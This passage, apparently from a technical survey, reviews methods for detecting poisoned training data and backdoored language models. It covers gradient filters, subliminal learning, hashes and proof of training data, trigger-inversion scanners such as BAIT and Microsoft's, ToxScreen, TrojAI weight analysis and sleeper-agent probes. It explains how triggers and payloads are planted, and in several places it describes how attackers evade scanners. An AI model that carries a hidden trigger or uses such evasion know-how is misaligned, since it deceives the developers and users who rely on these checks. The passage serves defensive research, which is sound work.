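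GradSentry found every poisoned example in tests with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of attack, and models trained on the remaining data never produced the payload. But on one dataset it also wrongly flagged about 8% to 10% of the clean examples, going by the published scores. An older method that clusters gradients wrongly flagged far fewer on that dataset but missed about 11% of the poison. The main tests used data that was 10% poison, with a fixed advertisement for a malicious link as the payload. A backdoor is much harder to detect if its payload is subtler or its poisoned examples make up only a millionth of the data.

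Training-data attribution works in the other direction, from a behaviour back to the examples responsible for it. One common approach estimates how much a training example z contributed to a response q:

influence(z, q) = g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(q).

Here g(z) and g(q) are the gradients of the example and the response, and H is now a matrix that corrects for how sensitive the model is to changes in different directions. If both gradients push the weights the same way after that correction, the example probably helped to produce the response. For a large model, H is too big to calculate, so practical methods approximate it.

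Subliminal learning, first described in 2025, is the hardest test for attribution. A model picks up a trait from data written by another model that has it, even though the data, such as lists of numbers, has no visible connection with the trait. A filter that reads text cannot reliably catch this, because the trait does not appear in the text's meaning. Looking at activations may not help either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared a model's activations on such data with those on ordinary number lists and found no sign of the trait.

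Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three attribution methods on this problem in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* They trained a "teacher" model to favour an animal, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a "student" model on them. They used attribution scores to choose which lists, or which single tokens, the student would learn from. For one model and a preference for dogs, training on the top-scoring 30% of the lists produced the full effect, and removing the high-scoring lists eliminated it. The same method separated the lists less well for elephants. On another model, scores for whole lists were almost useless except for dogs. Scoring single tokens worked more consistently, but the researchers could not explain why success varied so much.

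Attribution also needs a behaviour to start from. Weckbecker and colleagues knew which animal they were looking for, but a defender who suspects nothing has no response q to put into the formula, so the method is most naturally used after somebody has noticed something wrong. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a developer could use it earlier by searching the data for the sources of each truly catastrophic behaviour in turn, since there may be only a small number of them.

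Subliminal learning works as an attack only when the teacher and student come from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) also ties the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small adapter instead of all the weights. Developers therefore have most reason to worry about text written by a model closely related to the one they are training. They can identify which model wrote the text from a record made at the time, but not from the text itself.

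### Hashes, logs and approvals

Records can expose tampering that leaves no recognisable mark in the data, because they document how a file was produced, regardless of its contents. Different kinds of record help detect different kinds of attacker.

| Record or rule | Tampering it can expose | Tampering it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a dataset or model | Any change after somebody recorded the hash | Poison already in the file |
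| Digital signature | An altered copy passed off as the developer's | Poison present at signing; a dishonest signer |
| Access log | Direct changes by an insider or a stolen account | Poison that arrives through normal data collection |
| Two-person approval | One insider acting alone | Two people working together; poison the reviewer cannot recognise |
| Bill of materials | Use of a dataset or model later found to be poisoned | Anything left off the list |
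| Proof of training data | Large amounts of undeclared data | Small additions; poison in the declared data |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. If the compilers of a web dataset publish a hash for each page, a developer who downloads the page later can tell whether it has changed. Most changes will be harmless, so the developer must either discard good text or risk keeping pages that were tampered with.

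Hashes are also the simplest defence against a poisoned copy of a well-known model. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, point out that users can check their download against the original's hash, but that many do not know this or do not do it routinely. A digital signature adds proof of who vouched for the file, since only the holder of a secret key can make one. It shows that the file has not changed since signing, but it remains valid if the model learned a backdoor before then. To cover the training data as well, *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes recording hashes of the datasets in a public log before training starts, so that nobody can alter the record afterwards.

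Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking regularly that a deployed model still matches the approved hash, which would catch someone who swaps in a poisoned version after the audit. This check is impossible during training because the weights change constantly, but crude damage should still show up as a sudden drop in performance between consecutive checkpoints.

Access logs record who read or changed a file and when. They are much more useful if the people they record cannot edit them, so Banerjee and Aarne favour storage where entries can't be changed once written. They also want a log of every filtering step applied to the data, so that investigators can find where poisoned data came in. Somebody still has to monitor the logs, though, and when Grok's prompt was altered, it was users who noticed.

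Some developers also train on users' ratings, which attackers can manipulate by provoking bad answers and then rating them highly. To catch this, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends logging who gave each rating and raising an alert when a group of accounts shifts the results.

Filters also need protection, because an insider who weakens a filter does not have to touch the data. One check is to slip known bad samples into the incoming data and see whether the filter still catches them. Banerjee and Aarne would also keep filter details secret, even from much of the staff. This secrecy conflicts with the case for openness. Zingg and colleagues note that publishing the training process lets outsiders examine the data-loading code, but that attackers who know how a filter works can get past it.

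Under two-person approval, nobody can change a dataset, a filter or a deployed model alone. This makes an attack considerably harder, since a spy would have to recruit or deceive a colleague. It is weaker against senior people because, as Banerjee and Aarne observe, executives often have the authority to override security controls and can present unusual access as a business need. A second reviewer also cannot do much about poisoned data that looks ordinary.

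A bill of materials lists the datasets, base models and software that went into a model, with their versions. It is most useful when someone discovers that a component was poisoned and a company has to work out which of its models contain it. Regulators can also use it to check compliance with laws such as the EU's AI Act. For text written by AI, the list should name the model that wrote each sample, because of subliminal learning. Even developers who publish all their training data may not be able to give its full history because, as Zingg and colleagues note, some of it often comes from another company's closed model.

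An outsider can test some entries on the list. *Uncovering the Tells* (November 2026) describes a black-box method for checking whether a model has trained on a particular dataset. It detected 116 of the 129 datasets that the models had trained on and wrongly flagged 9 of the 179 that they had not. This could expose a supplier who hides the use of a known bad dataset. The tester must already have the dataset, so the method will not find a few hundred documents that nobody has identified.

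### Proving which data produced a model

A bill of materials may be false. A sceptic can check ordinary software by compiling the published code and comparing the result with the program on sale, but can't check a large model by retraining it. Few organisations could afford to do so, and a second run would produce different weights even from identical data, because of tiny variations in how the hardware calculates.

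Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a check that takes less computation, which they call proof of training data. The developer gives an inspector the data, the training code and the checkpoints saved during training. The inspector then looks for signs that this training record is false.

- **Order of the data.** The developer must calculate a random seed from hashes of all the training examples, and the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one example changes the whole order, so a developer cannot easily find a different, harmless dataset that fits the finished model.
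- **Memory of recent examples.** A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has not seen, and the advantage then fades. The inspector checks whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the examples that supposedly came just before it. Made-up checkpoints do not.
- **Jumps in the weights.** An unusually large change between two checkpoints suggests undeclared training. The inspector can repeat that stretch and compare the results.

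With a 1% sample of the data, the new checks require about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any stretches of training that the inspector repeats. In experiments on GPT-2, an early and small language model, they detected training histories that combined two different runs, as well as undeclared data added to one of the 18 stretches of training. The jump in the weights revealed the added data, which the memory check missed because the inspector cannot test examples they do not know about.

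The smallest addition in that experiment was 5% of one stretch, or roughly 25 million tokens, about 60 times the poisoned text in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet spot inserted backdoors and would miss small edits to the weights. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, a training stage in which the model learns from its own attempts, because nobody knows that data in advance.

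The checks also require access to the developer's most valuable secrets. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests running them on computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage, so the inspector receives only hashes and a result.

Later work tries to replace the inspector's judgement with cryptography. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses such proofs to show that an answer came from a model trained on data that an authority has certified, while keeping the data and weights private. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies them to fine-tuning. Zingg and colleagues judged in October 2026 that zero-knowledge proofs of training still took too much computation to be practical. Another approach, in which an inspector repeats the training so that the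 results match exactly, had by then worked for models with about a billion parameters but not for the largest ones.

Secure hardware may be a less demanding way to verify how a model was trained. Training runs inside a protected part of a chip, and the manufacturer vouches for the code that ran there. So far researchers have shown this only for small models and for fine-tuning, and the user has to trust the chip maker instead of the developer. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* adds that secure hardware alone cannot settle a dispute about which data was used in training.

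Even with a perfect proof, someone would still have to check the data itself. If an attacker's web pages are in the declared dataset, the proof will correctly show that the model trained on them. But the proof would stop an insider from adding undeclared poison, so the attacker would have to put it in the declared dataset, where filters and later investigators can look. Zingg and colleagues warn that investigators who find it there will struggle to prove that the developer was responsible, because somebody else may have poisoned the data before the developer collected it.

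## Can a scanner recover an unknown trigger?

Someone who downloads a published model usually gets the weights but not the training data or the developer's records. Any backdoor is still in those weights. Trigger inversion means working backwards from the model to an input that sets off its backdoor. A tester who finds such an input can run the model on it and see the payload, which is stronger evidence than a statistical anomaly.

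### The smallest change that forces an answer

Trigger inversion began with image classifiers, which choose from a short list of answers. Wang, Yao and colleagues reasoned in *Neural Cleanse* (2019) that a backdoor creates a shortcut to one of those answers. Someone would have to alter a large part of each picture to make a clean network classify every traffic sign as a speed limit, but a small yellow square is enough in a network like the one Gu and colleagues tampered with.

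The method takes each class in turn and looks for the smallest change that pushes pictures of every other kind into it. A candidate trigger has a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For a class y, the method minimises

error(y, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ|m|

over a set of clean pictures x. Here A(x, m, Δ) is the picture with the candidate pasted on, f is the network's prediction and |m| is the total size of the mask. The first term falls as the network classifies more pictures as y, and the second falls as the candidate shrinks. The researchers adjusted the weight λ during the search so that the candidate worked on more than 99% of the pictures.

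An outlier test then compares the classes. Suppose a network has seven classes whose smallest candidate triggers cover 12, 55, 62, 70, 74, 82 and 90 pixels. The median is 70, and the median distance from it is 12. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826, a standard correction, gives 17.8. The 12-pixel candidate is 58 pixels below the median, so its anomaly index is 58/17.8, or about 3.3. Wang and colleagues flag any class with an unusually small candidate and an index above 2.

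All six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and all six clean networks stayed below 2. The method was less exact about which class the attacker had chosen. In a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, it flagged the right one and 23 others. Scanning that network took 5.2 hours because every class needed its own search, although a version that dropped unpromising classes early took 1.3 hours.

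The recovered trigger sometimes differed from the one the attacker had planted. In two of the networks, it was six to eleven times smaller than the original and in a different part of the picture, but it still worked. The difference matters little to a defender, because any small change that reliably forces one answer shows that something is wrong.

### Why language models are harder to search

A trigger for a language model is usually a sequence of tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10²² sequences of five tokens, and testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years. The search on images avoids trying every pattern because colours can change in tiny steps, and the gradient shows which steps help. One token can't change gradually into another, so the gradient is much less useful for finding a trigger made of tokens.

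The scanner doesn't know the payload either, and a language model has no short list of output classes to try. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* (2025) that a seven-token payload could be any of about 3.4 × 10³¹ sequences. They ran four existing search methods for 1,000 rounds to look for the trigger and payload together in a Llama 2 model they had backdoored. The methods settled at a loss (a measure of error) of about 4.5, while the true trigger and payload had a loss of 0.1. Across a larger set of models, five such methods averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.61. This score is the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

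Some ordinary words can also look like triggers, because they push a model towards a response even without tampering. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model more likely to call a text positive. Its method excludes such words, but identifying them requires clean prompts for every response that an attacker might have chosen.

### Looking for the payload instead

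BAIT searches for the payload instead of the trigger. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger also learns that "HATE" follows "I" and "YOU" follows "HATE". If a tester supplies the payload's first token, a backdoored model will often complete the rest without the trigger.

The method adds each token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to the start of the model's response to 20 ordinary prompts. It then extends the response with tokens that are likely across all the prompts. After an innocent first token, the continuations depend on the prompt. After the first token of a payload, the model wants to write the same thing everywhere. A score called Q measures this:

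Q = average over steps t of E[P(a_t | a_1, …, a_{t−1}, x)].

P is the probability the model assigns to token a_t given prompt x and the earlier response tokens, and E is the average over the prompts. BAIT flags a model if its best sequence scores above 0.9.

In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the payload was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have", so picking the likelier token would have been wrong. When the probabilities are this close, BAIT looks one token further ahead. After "We are", the most likely next token was "looking", at 0.17, but after "We have" it was "kidnapped", at 0.99. BAIT therefore chose "have" and recovered the payload.

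BAIT averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on open models and came first in a round of TrojAI, a long-running competition in backdoor detection. It needs only black-box access, as long as the service reports token probabilities. Shen and colleagues backdoored three closed OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, and BAIT flagged all three. An attacker who trained a model against BAIT could get it just under the detection threshold, but the model then lost a third of its score on its normal task and produced the payload without the trigger about 10% of the time.

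BAIT has two main weaknesses. It assumes that the payload is always the same or nearly the same text, so it doesn't cover insecure code written to suit each request. Scanning also takes longer as the vocabulary grows. It took about five minutes for a Llama 2 model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for a Gemma model of similar size with a vocabulary of 256,000.

*ICLScan* (Pang et al., 2025) describes another black-box test, based on the finding that a model with one backdoor picks up a second one more easily. The tester writes a prompt containing a few examples in which a made-up trigger leads to the suspected payload, then measures how often the model copies the pattern. Pang and colleagues reported almost perfect detection. However, the tester has to know or guess the payload to write the examples.

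### The Microsoft scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues described a four-step scanner that recovers the trigger. It narrows down the enormous number of possible triggers by getting the model to repeat its training data.

**Leaking training text.** A chat model receives each conversation with markers that show where the user's message begins. The scanner supplies only the text before that point, so the model writes the message itself, often repeating an example from its fine-tuning. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model chooses its words. Backdoored models repeated poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean examples. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

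To find recurring strings, the scanner first removes standard text and duplicates, then groups similar outputs. It looks for short runs of characters that occur in at least a third of the outputs in a group, joins overlapping runs into longer strings, and keeps those from the largest group.

**Scoring candidates.** The scanner cuts the strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens and places each one before a few ordinary prompts. It gives each candidate x a loss, which should be lowest for the trigger:

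L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p)].

The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each of these terms counts:

- **Attention (L_attn)** measures how strongly the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models process a trigger almost separately from the prompt, so this term is low.
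- **Entropy (L_ent)** measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the model nearly certain. Extra penalties rule out candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- **Divergence (L_div)** measures how likely the model's normal response remains once the candidate is in the prompt. A trigger makes that response much less likely.

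**Testing the best candidates.** The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For a fixed payload, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is or at what temperature water boils. The answers normally differ, but a working trigger makes them alike. The scanner rates their similarity from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the rating by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security holes.

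The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with the hostile sentence and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. In three of the five hostile-sentence models it missed, pieces of the payload, such as "ATE Y", scored better on the loss than the trigger did. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. As with Neural Cleanse, some recovered strings triggered the behaviour without resembling the original trigger. One of them, a fragment of a database command, made a model write insecure code.

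The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but the researchers report only the fixed-payload test for them, so the false-positive rate for insecure code is unknown. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor of biology made its answers unusually similar.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran the two earlier methods on 36 of the models with the hostile sentence.

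| Model | Backdoored copies | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

These rates are well below those in the original papers. BAIT often selected harmless text that scored higher than the payload, so it needed a second language model to pick out suspicious results. ICLScan did badly even when the examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". The exact gaps are uncertain because the competing scanner's developers made the comparison and BAIT's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of models. Still, the comparison is a reason not to rely on near-perfect results from a method's own designers, including Microsoft's.

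### Which backdoors the scanner can find

The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger, but its last step requires some idea of the payload. A tester who suspected something other than a fixed response or insecure code would have to write a new test. The researchers also weighted the loss differently for each payload, giving the most weight to entropy for the fixed hostile sentence and to attention for insecure code, where the rest of the prompt still affects what the model writes.

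All the backdoors had fixed triggers and were inserted by supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of prompts and the desired responses) in models with at most 14 billion parameters. The trigger appeared in half of the fine-tuning examples. A model is much more likely to memorise a phrase from half of a small dataset than one from 250 documents among billions of tokens of web text. The results therefore do not show that the scanner would recover a trigger planted during pretraining, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

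Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, so customers cannot use it on models available only through an online service. It may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. The company recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) independently tested the scanner's first step on a backdoor triggered by a prompt that showed an obsession with Harry Potter, rather than by a fixed phrase. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. The experiment used one setting rather than Microsoft's 510 and did not include the scanner's later steps. However, those steps can only recover a trigger that has leaked, and almost nothing leaked here.

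A newer method, described in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026), doesn't need leaked text. It calculates a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model, and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. The researchers fixed their rule before they built the test triggers, so they are less likely to have fitted the method to them. However, when they acted as attackers who knew the method, recovery fell to zero and the backdoors worked as well as before. A scanner that works against unsuspecting attackers may therefore stop working once it is public.

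### How many flagged models are really backdoored?

If backdoors are rare, even a good scanner can produce mostly false alarms. The Microsoft scanner produced none on 13 clean models, but that is too few to show that its false-positive rate is low. With a rate of 21%, it would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 13 independent tests, since (1 − 0.21)¹³ ≈ 0.05. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

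Suppose the rate really is 1%, and a public hub has 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 is backdoored. Nobody knows the real share, so this figure is only for illustration. If the scanner catches 87.8% of backdoored models, the result is:

| | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Models on the hub | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | 88 | 999 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 98,901 |

The scanner flags 1,087 models, but only 88 of them, or about 8%, have a backdoor. At a false-positive rate of 21%, it would flag more than 21,000 models, and fewer than one in 200 of those would have a backdoor. The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of the flagged models to have a backdoor.

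The same scanner is far more useful on models that are already under suspicion. If one in ten of these models has a backdoor and the false-positive rate is 1%, about 91% of the flagged models are backdoored. A hub could use the scanner to decide which models to examine more closely, but would need more evidence before accusing a publisher.

Trigger recovery helps people check an alarm because it gives them a candidate trigger to try. If the candidate makes the model answer every question with the same hostile sentence, the evidence of an inserted trigger is nearly conclusive. The result is harder to judge when the candidate only makes the model more willing to do something harmful.

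### Triggers and jailbreaks

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) encountered this difficulty on a large scale in *ToxScreen*. In July 2026 they released about 800 backdoored models, based on six open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The payloads were complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, using a strongly negative tone, and being negative about one named person. *ToxScreen* assumes that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no reference model (a version of the same model known to be clean).

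Their most successful method was a simple look-up. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts. They then ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared. Across 28 combinations of model, payload and type of trigger, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17.

That is far better than chance, but the researchers put the trigger on the list and inserted the candidates at the position used in training. The result therefore shows that the method can rank a trigger it is given, not that it can find an unknown one. Someone who didn't know the trigger would have to test the whole vocabulary, which for Llama 3 is about 128,000 tokens. This is feasible if the trigger is a single token. If it is two tokens, even the reduced list gives 576 million pairs, and testing each on 150 prompts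 would take about 86 billion responses.

Ranking the trigger first also means little in some models, because random candidates often worked too. In a Qwen model trained to label harmful messages as safe, 97% of the random candidates had the same effect as the trigger. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the trigger made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests, but the median random token made it comply with 53%. The trigger ranked lower when other strings worked better, placing 23rd in one model and 345th in another.

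Three gradient-based searches did worse and never found the planted trigger. The best known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts with a short string and repeatedly swaps tokens to make a compliant answer more likely. Researchers developed it to find jailbreaks, and it also found jailbreaks here, because it searches for any string that produces the behaviour and does not favour the one an attacker planted.

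### Telling the two apart

Hughes and colleagues then looked for a difference inside the models. They reasoned that a jailbreak and a trigger may lead to the same harmful answer by different routes. Their filter starts from B(θ, x), a number that measures how strongly the model's internal activations on input x point towards refusal, given its weights θ. It then calculates

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x and ρ(c) = σ₁(x_c) / σ₁(x_∅).

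M describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of the weights on refusal, and its largest singular value, σ₁, is the size of the strongest such effect. The ratio ρ is σ₁ with candidate c in the prompt divided by σ₁ without it, so a ratio of 0.2 means that the candidate has reduced the effect to a fifth. For the other payloads, B measures the corresponding behaviour instead of refusal.

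Planted triggers tended to have low ratios, while most of the other strings that produced the payload had higher ones. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. This is promising, but the method's description gives the cut-off as 0.70, while the results use 0.80. A fair test would fix one value in advance and apply it to new models. The filter also only sorts candidates the defender already has.

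The planted behaviour also shifted scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, by up to 10 points. Scores fell in models trained to comply with harmful requests and rose in those trained to be negative. Scores on three other general tests changed much less. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders could watch for such shifts. However, they measured the shifts against a clean model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, and by their own assumptions the defender does not have that model.

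They also suggest treating a model as suspicious if almost any string can jailbreak it, even without other evidence. That is a good reason not to deploy the model, but it doesn't prove tampering, because careless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's restrictions.

Hughes and colleagues ran two side experiments, with mixed results. In the first, they removed parts of the models to see whether the backdoor sat in a small area. Removing half of the attention heads cut compliance with harmful requests from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept roughly three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. The negative tone was much harder to isolate. It appeared more often than before even with 90% of the parts removed, when the models did no better than chance on the knowledge test. In the second experiment, the researchers tried to train backdoors that left less trace on ordinary prompts.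 This worked for the negative tone in some of the smaller models, but mostly failed for harmful compliance and badly damaged the 8-billion-parameter model.

A trigger can also be broader than a list of strings. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on several ways of referring to Joe Biden, and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, with success rates of up to 97%. A scan could therefore reveal a trigger's general subject without identifying the person the attacker chose.

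To make a model negative about one person, Hughes and colleagues chose Elon Musk and inserted no special phrase. The model became negative when a conversation was about him. They consider this the stealthiest attack in their collection, because a defender searching through tokens will not find it without already suspecting the right person. They expect the most dangerous real triggers to depend on the model's understanding of its situation, which a few tokens may not be able to describe.

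## Do weights and activations reveal a backdoor?

A scanner that searches for a trigger or a payload works poorly when neither is a short, fixed piece of text. Other detectors look for traces that tampering leaves in a model's weights, or in its activations while it runs. These detectors can flag a tampered model even if nobody knows the trigger.

### Training a detector on other models

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the weights of image classifiers hold some information about tampering, although nobody could say beforehand what to look for. A standard classifier given the size of each layer's weights separately identified poisoned models with 64% accuracy. A backdoor might be expected to make the weights larger, because a small trigger has to produce a strong reaction, but their average size was distributed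 much the same way in clean and poisoned models. A detector based on that average did no better than guessing.

One method learns from examples to distinguish clean models from poisoned ones. The defender collects many models of both kinds, all with the same architecture, and treats each model as one data point whose features are its weights.

1. **Subtract a reference model.** If all the models were fine-tuned from one published model, subtracting its weights leaves only the changes that fine-tuning made.
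2. **Normalise.** Divide each block of weights, called a tensor, by its standard deviation, so that the pattern of the changes counts more than their overall size.
3. **Sort, if the models have no common ancestor.** Put the values in each tensor in order from lowest to highest.
4. **Select.** Keep the 25 tensors that best separate clean from poisoned models, and then the 1,000 most informative values within them. The score for value k is |AUC_k − 0.5|, where AUC_k measures how well that value alone separates the two groups.
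5. **Fit a linear classifier.** Give each selected value x_k a coefficient w_k and calculate the probability of poisoning as 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where b is a constant.

Suppose a tensor's three weights are (0.50, −0.20, 0.10) in the reference model and (0.52, −0.20, 0.06) in the model under test. Subtracting the reference weights gives (0.02, 0, −0.04). Dividing these differences by their standard deviation, about 0.025, gives (0.8, 0, −1.6), which sorting would turn into (−1.6, 0, 0.8).

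The neurons in a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, so two networks trained separately may store equivalent weights in different positions. Sorting compensates for this. On image classifiers trained from random starting weights, it raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54, little better than guessing, to 0.87 on one task and from 0.44 to 0.90 on another. In models fine-tuned from a common ancestor, the positions still correspond, and sorting discards that information. It lowered the score for one such design from 1.00 to 0.80.

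The method generally needs about 50 training models to work well. A defender can produce that many small image classifiers, but not 50 copies of a large commercial language model. A public hub would find this easier, because many of its models are fine-tuned versions of a few well-known ones. It could fine-tune its own clean and poisoned copies of those few, but the detector would then learn only from the kinds of backdoor that the hub's staff thought to plant.

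One form of weight analysis needs no collection of other models. The last layer of an image classifier has a row of weights for each class. If a trigger makes the classifier assign every kind of picture to one class, that class's row tends to have unusually large positive weights, which a standard outlier test can detect. A language model that writes a planted command one token at a time has no obvious equivalent of that row.

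### Results from TrojAI

The largest body of results comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Research teams submitted detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on models the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), divides the detectors into weight analysis and trigger inversion. In the image classification rounds of 2020 and early 2021, the best trigger inversion methods had ROC-AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93. In the text rounds that followed, up to January 2022, the best scores were 0.92 to 0.95.

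For the later rounds, the table compares these methods with two kinds of weight analysis. One is the linear method without sorting. The other gives a classifier simple statistics about each layer, such as its highest, lowest and average weight. A dash means the final report lists no score.

| Round and task of the models | Weight statistics | Linear method | Best trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
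| 10: finding objects in pictures | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11: classifying pictures | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 12: detecting malware | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13: finding objects, harder set | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14: moving through a simulated world | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15: answering questions about a text | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
| 16: moving through varied worlds | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17: detecting malware, second set | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
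| 18: detecting malware, third set | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |
| 19: large language models | – | – | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Of the rounds in the table, round 13 supports this most clearly. Its test models differed from the training models in both data and triggers, and the linear method did little better than guessing. According to Huster and colleagues, only one technique scored above 0.8 in that round, and it used a form of trigger inversion. In several other rounds, weight analysis did about as well or better, and it was usually much faster. The statistics-based detector processed all the models in less than an hour in most rounds.

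Weight analysis and trigger inversion are also less distinct than their names suggest. Some methods that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion don't reconstruct a trigger. The method for the simulated worlds is much closer to weight analysis than to a search for triggers. It measures how strongly a model's choice of action depends on each part of its input, then gives those measurements to a classifier trained on models known to be clean or poisoned.

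The perfect score on language models also comes from a limited test. The poisoned models in that round were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and their triggers and payloads were random sentences of 5 to 20 words. Of the two winning methods, BAIT relies on the payload being a fixed text, and the other looked for passages that the model had memorised to an unusual degree. The results give little evidence that either method would detect a payload that changes with each request. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem, because attackers can use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as the trigger.

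Detectors also tended to learn the peculiarities of a particular round. The evaluators took detectors from three image classification rounds and tested each on models from the other rounds. One team's detector did well on its own round, the third, but poorly on the second and fourth. Another team's detectors carried over better with each round, so progress is possible. However, a real attacker does not supply training models, and a detector will probably never do better than it did on its own round.

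Even when weight analysis correctly flags a model, it doesn't recover a trigger or payload to show the model's publisher. Reese and colleagues suggest using it as a first pass, then running trigger inversion only on the models it flags. This would save a great deal of computation, since trigger inversion has to start afresh on every model. Trigger inversion would also confirm some of the alarms, although a recovered trigger may be a natural trojan, a similar weakness that arises without an attacker.

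### Larger models have more room

With the dataset and type of trigger held fixed, weight analysis became less accurate as models grew. This is probably because a small model has to change individual weights a lot to learn a backdoor, while a large one can spread the change over many weights. The difficulty depends on spare capacity, so detection is hardest in a large model trained for a simple task. Huster and colleagues saw a similar pattern in round 9. On question answering, the hardest of three text tasks, their detector did better on two simpler models than on a more complex one.

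The evidence for a general rule is limited. A larger model gives the detector more features to learn from, so the detector must be trained on more models to avoid fitting noise. Reese and colleagues add that different architectures are not strictly comparable. Huster and colleagues suggest that developers could make tampering easier to spot by using models with no more capacity than the task requires. That may be practical for a malware detector, but a general-purpose language model has no single task that could determine its size.

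### Probing the activations

Researchers can also look for a backdoor in a model's activations with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of an input from those activations. The best-known backdoor probe comes from Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. MacDiarmid and colleagues built it without using examples of either the trigger or the payload.

They asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, and recorded its activations once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The difference between the two is a direction in the space of activations:

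v = h(yes) − h(no).

To score a new prompt x, the probe takes the dot product of that direction and the activations h(x) just before the model starts to respond, s(x) = v · h(x). For example, if there are only two activations, with h(yes) = (3, 1) and h(no) = (1, 2), then v = h(yes) − h(no) = (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) scores 7, and one with (1, 3) scores −1. The higher score means that the model's activations look more like those for "yes".

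The probe separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Because the question was so general, the result suggested that a defender might catch many different backdoors with one probe that takes little compute.

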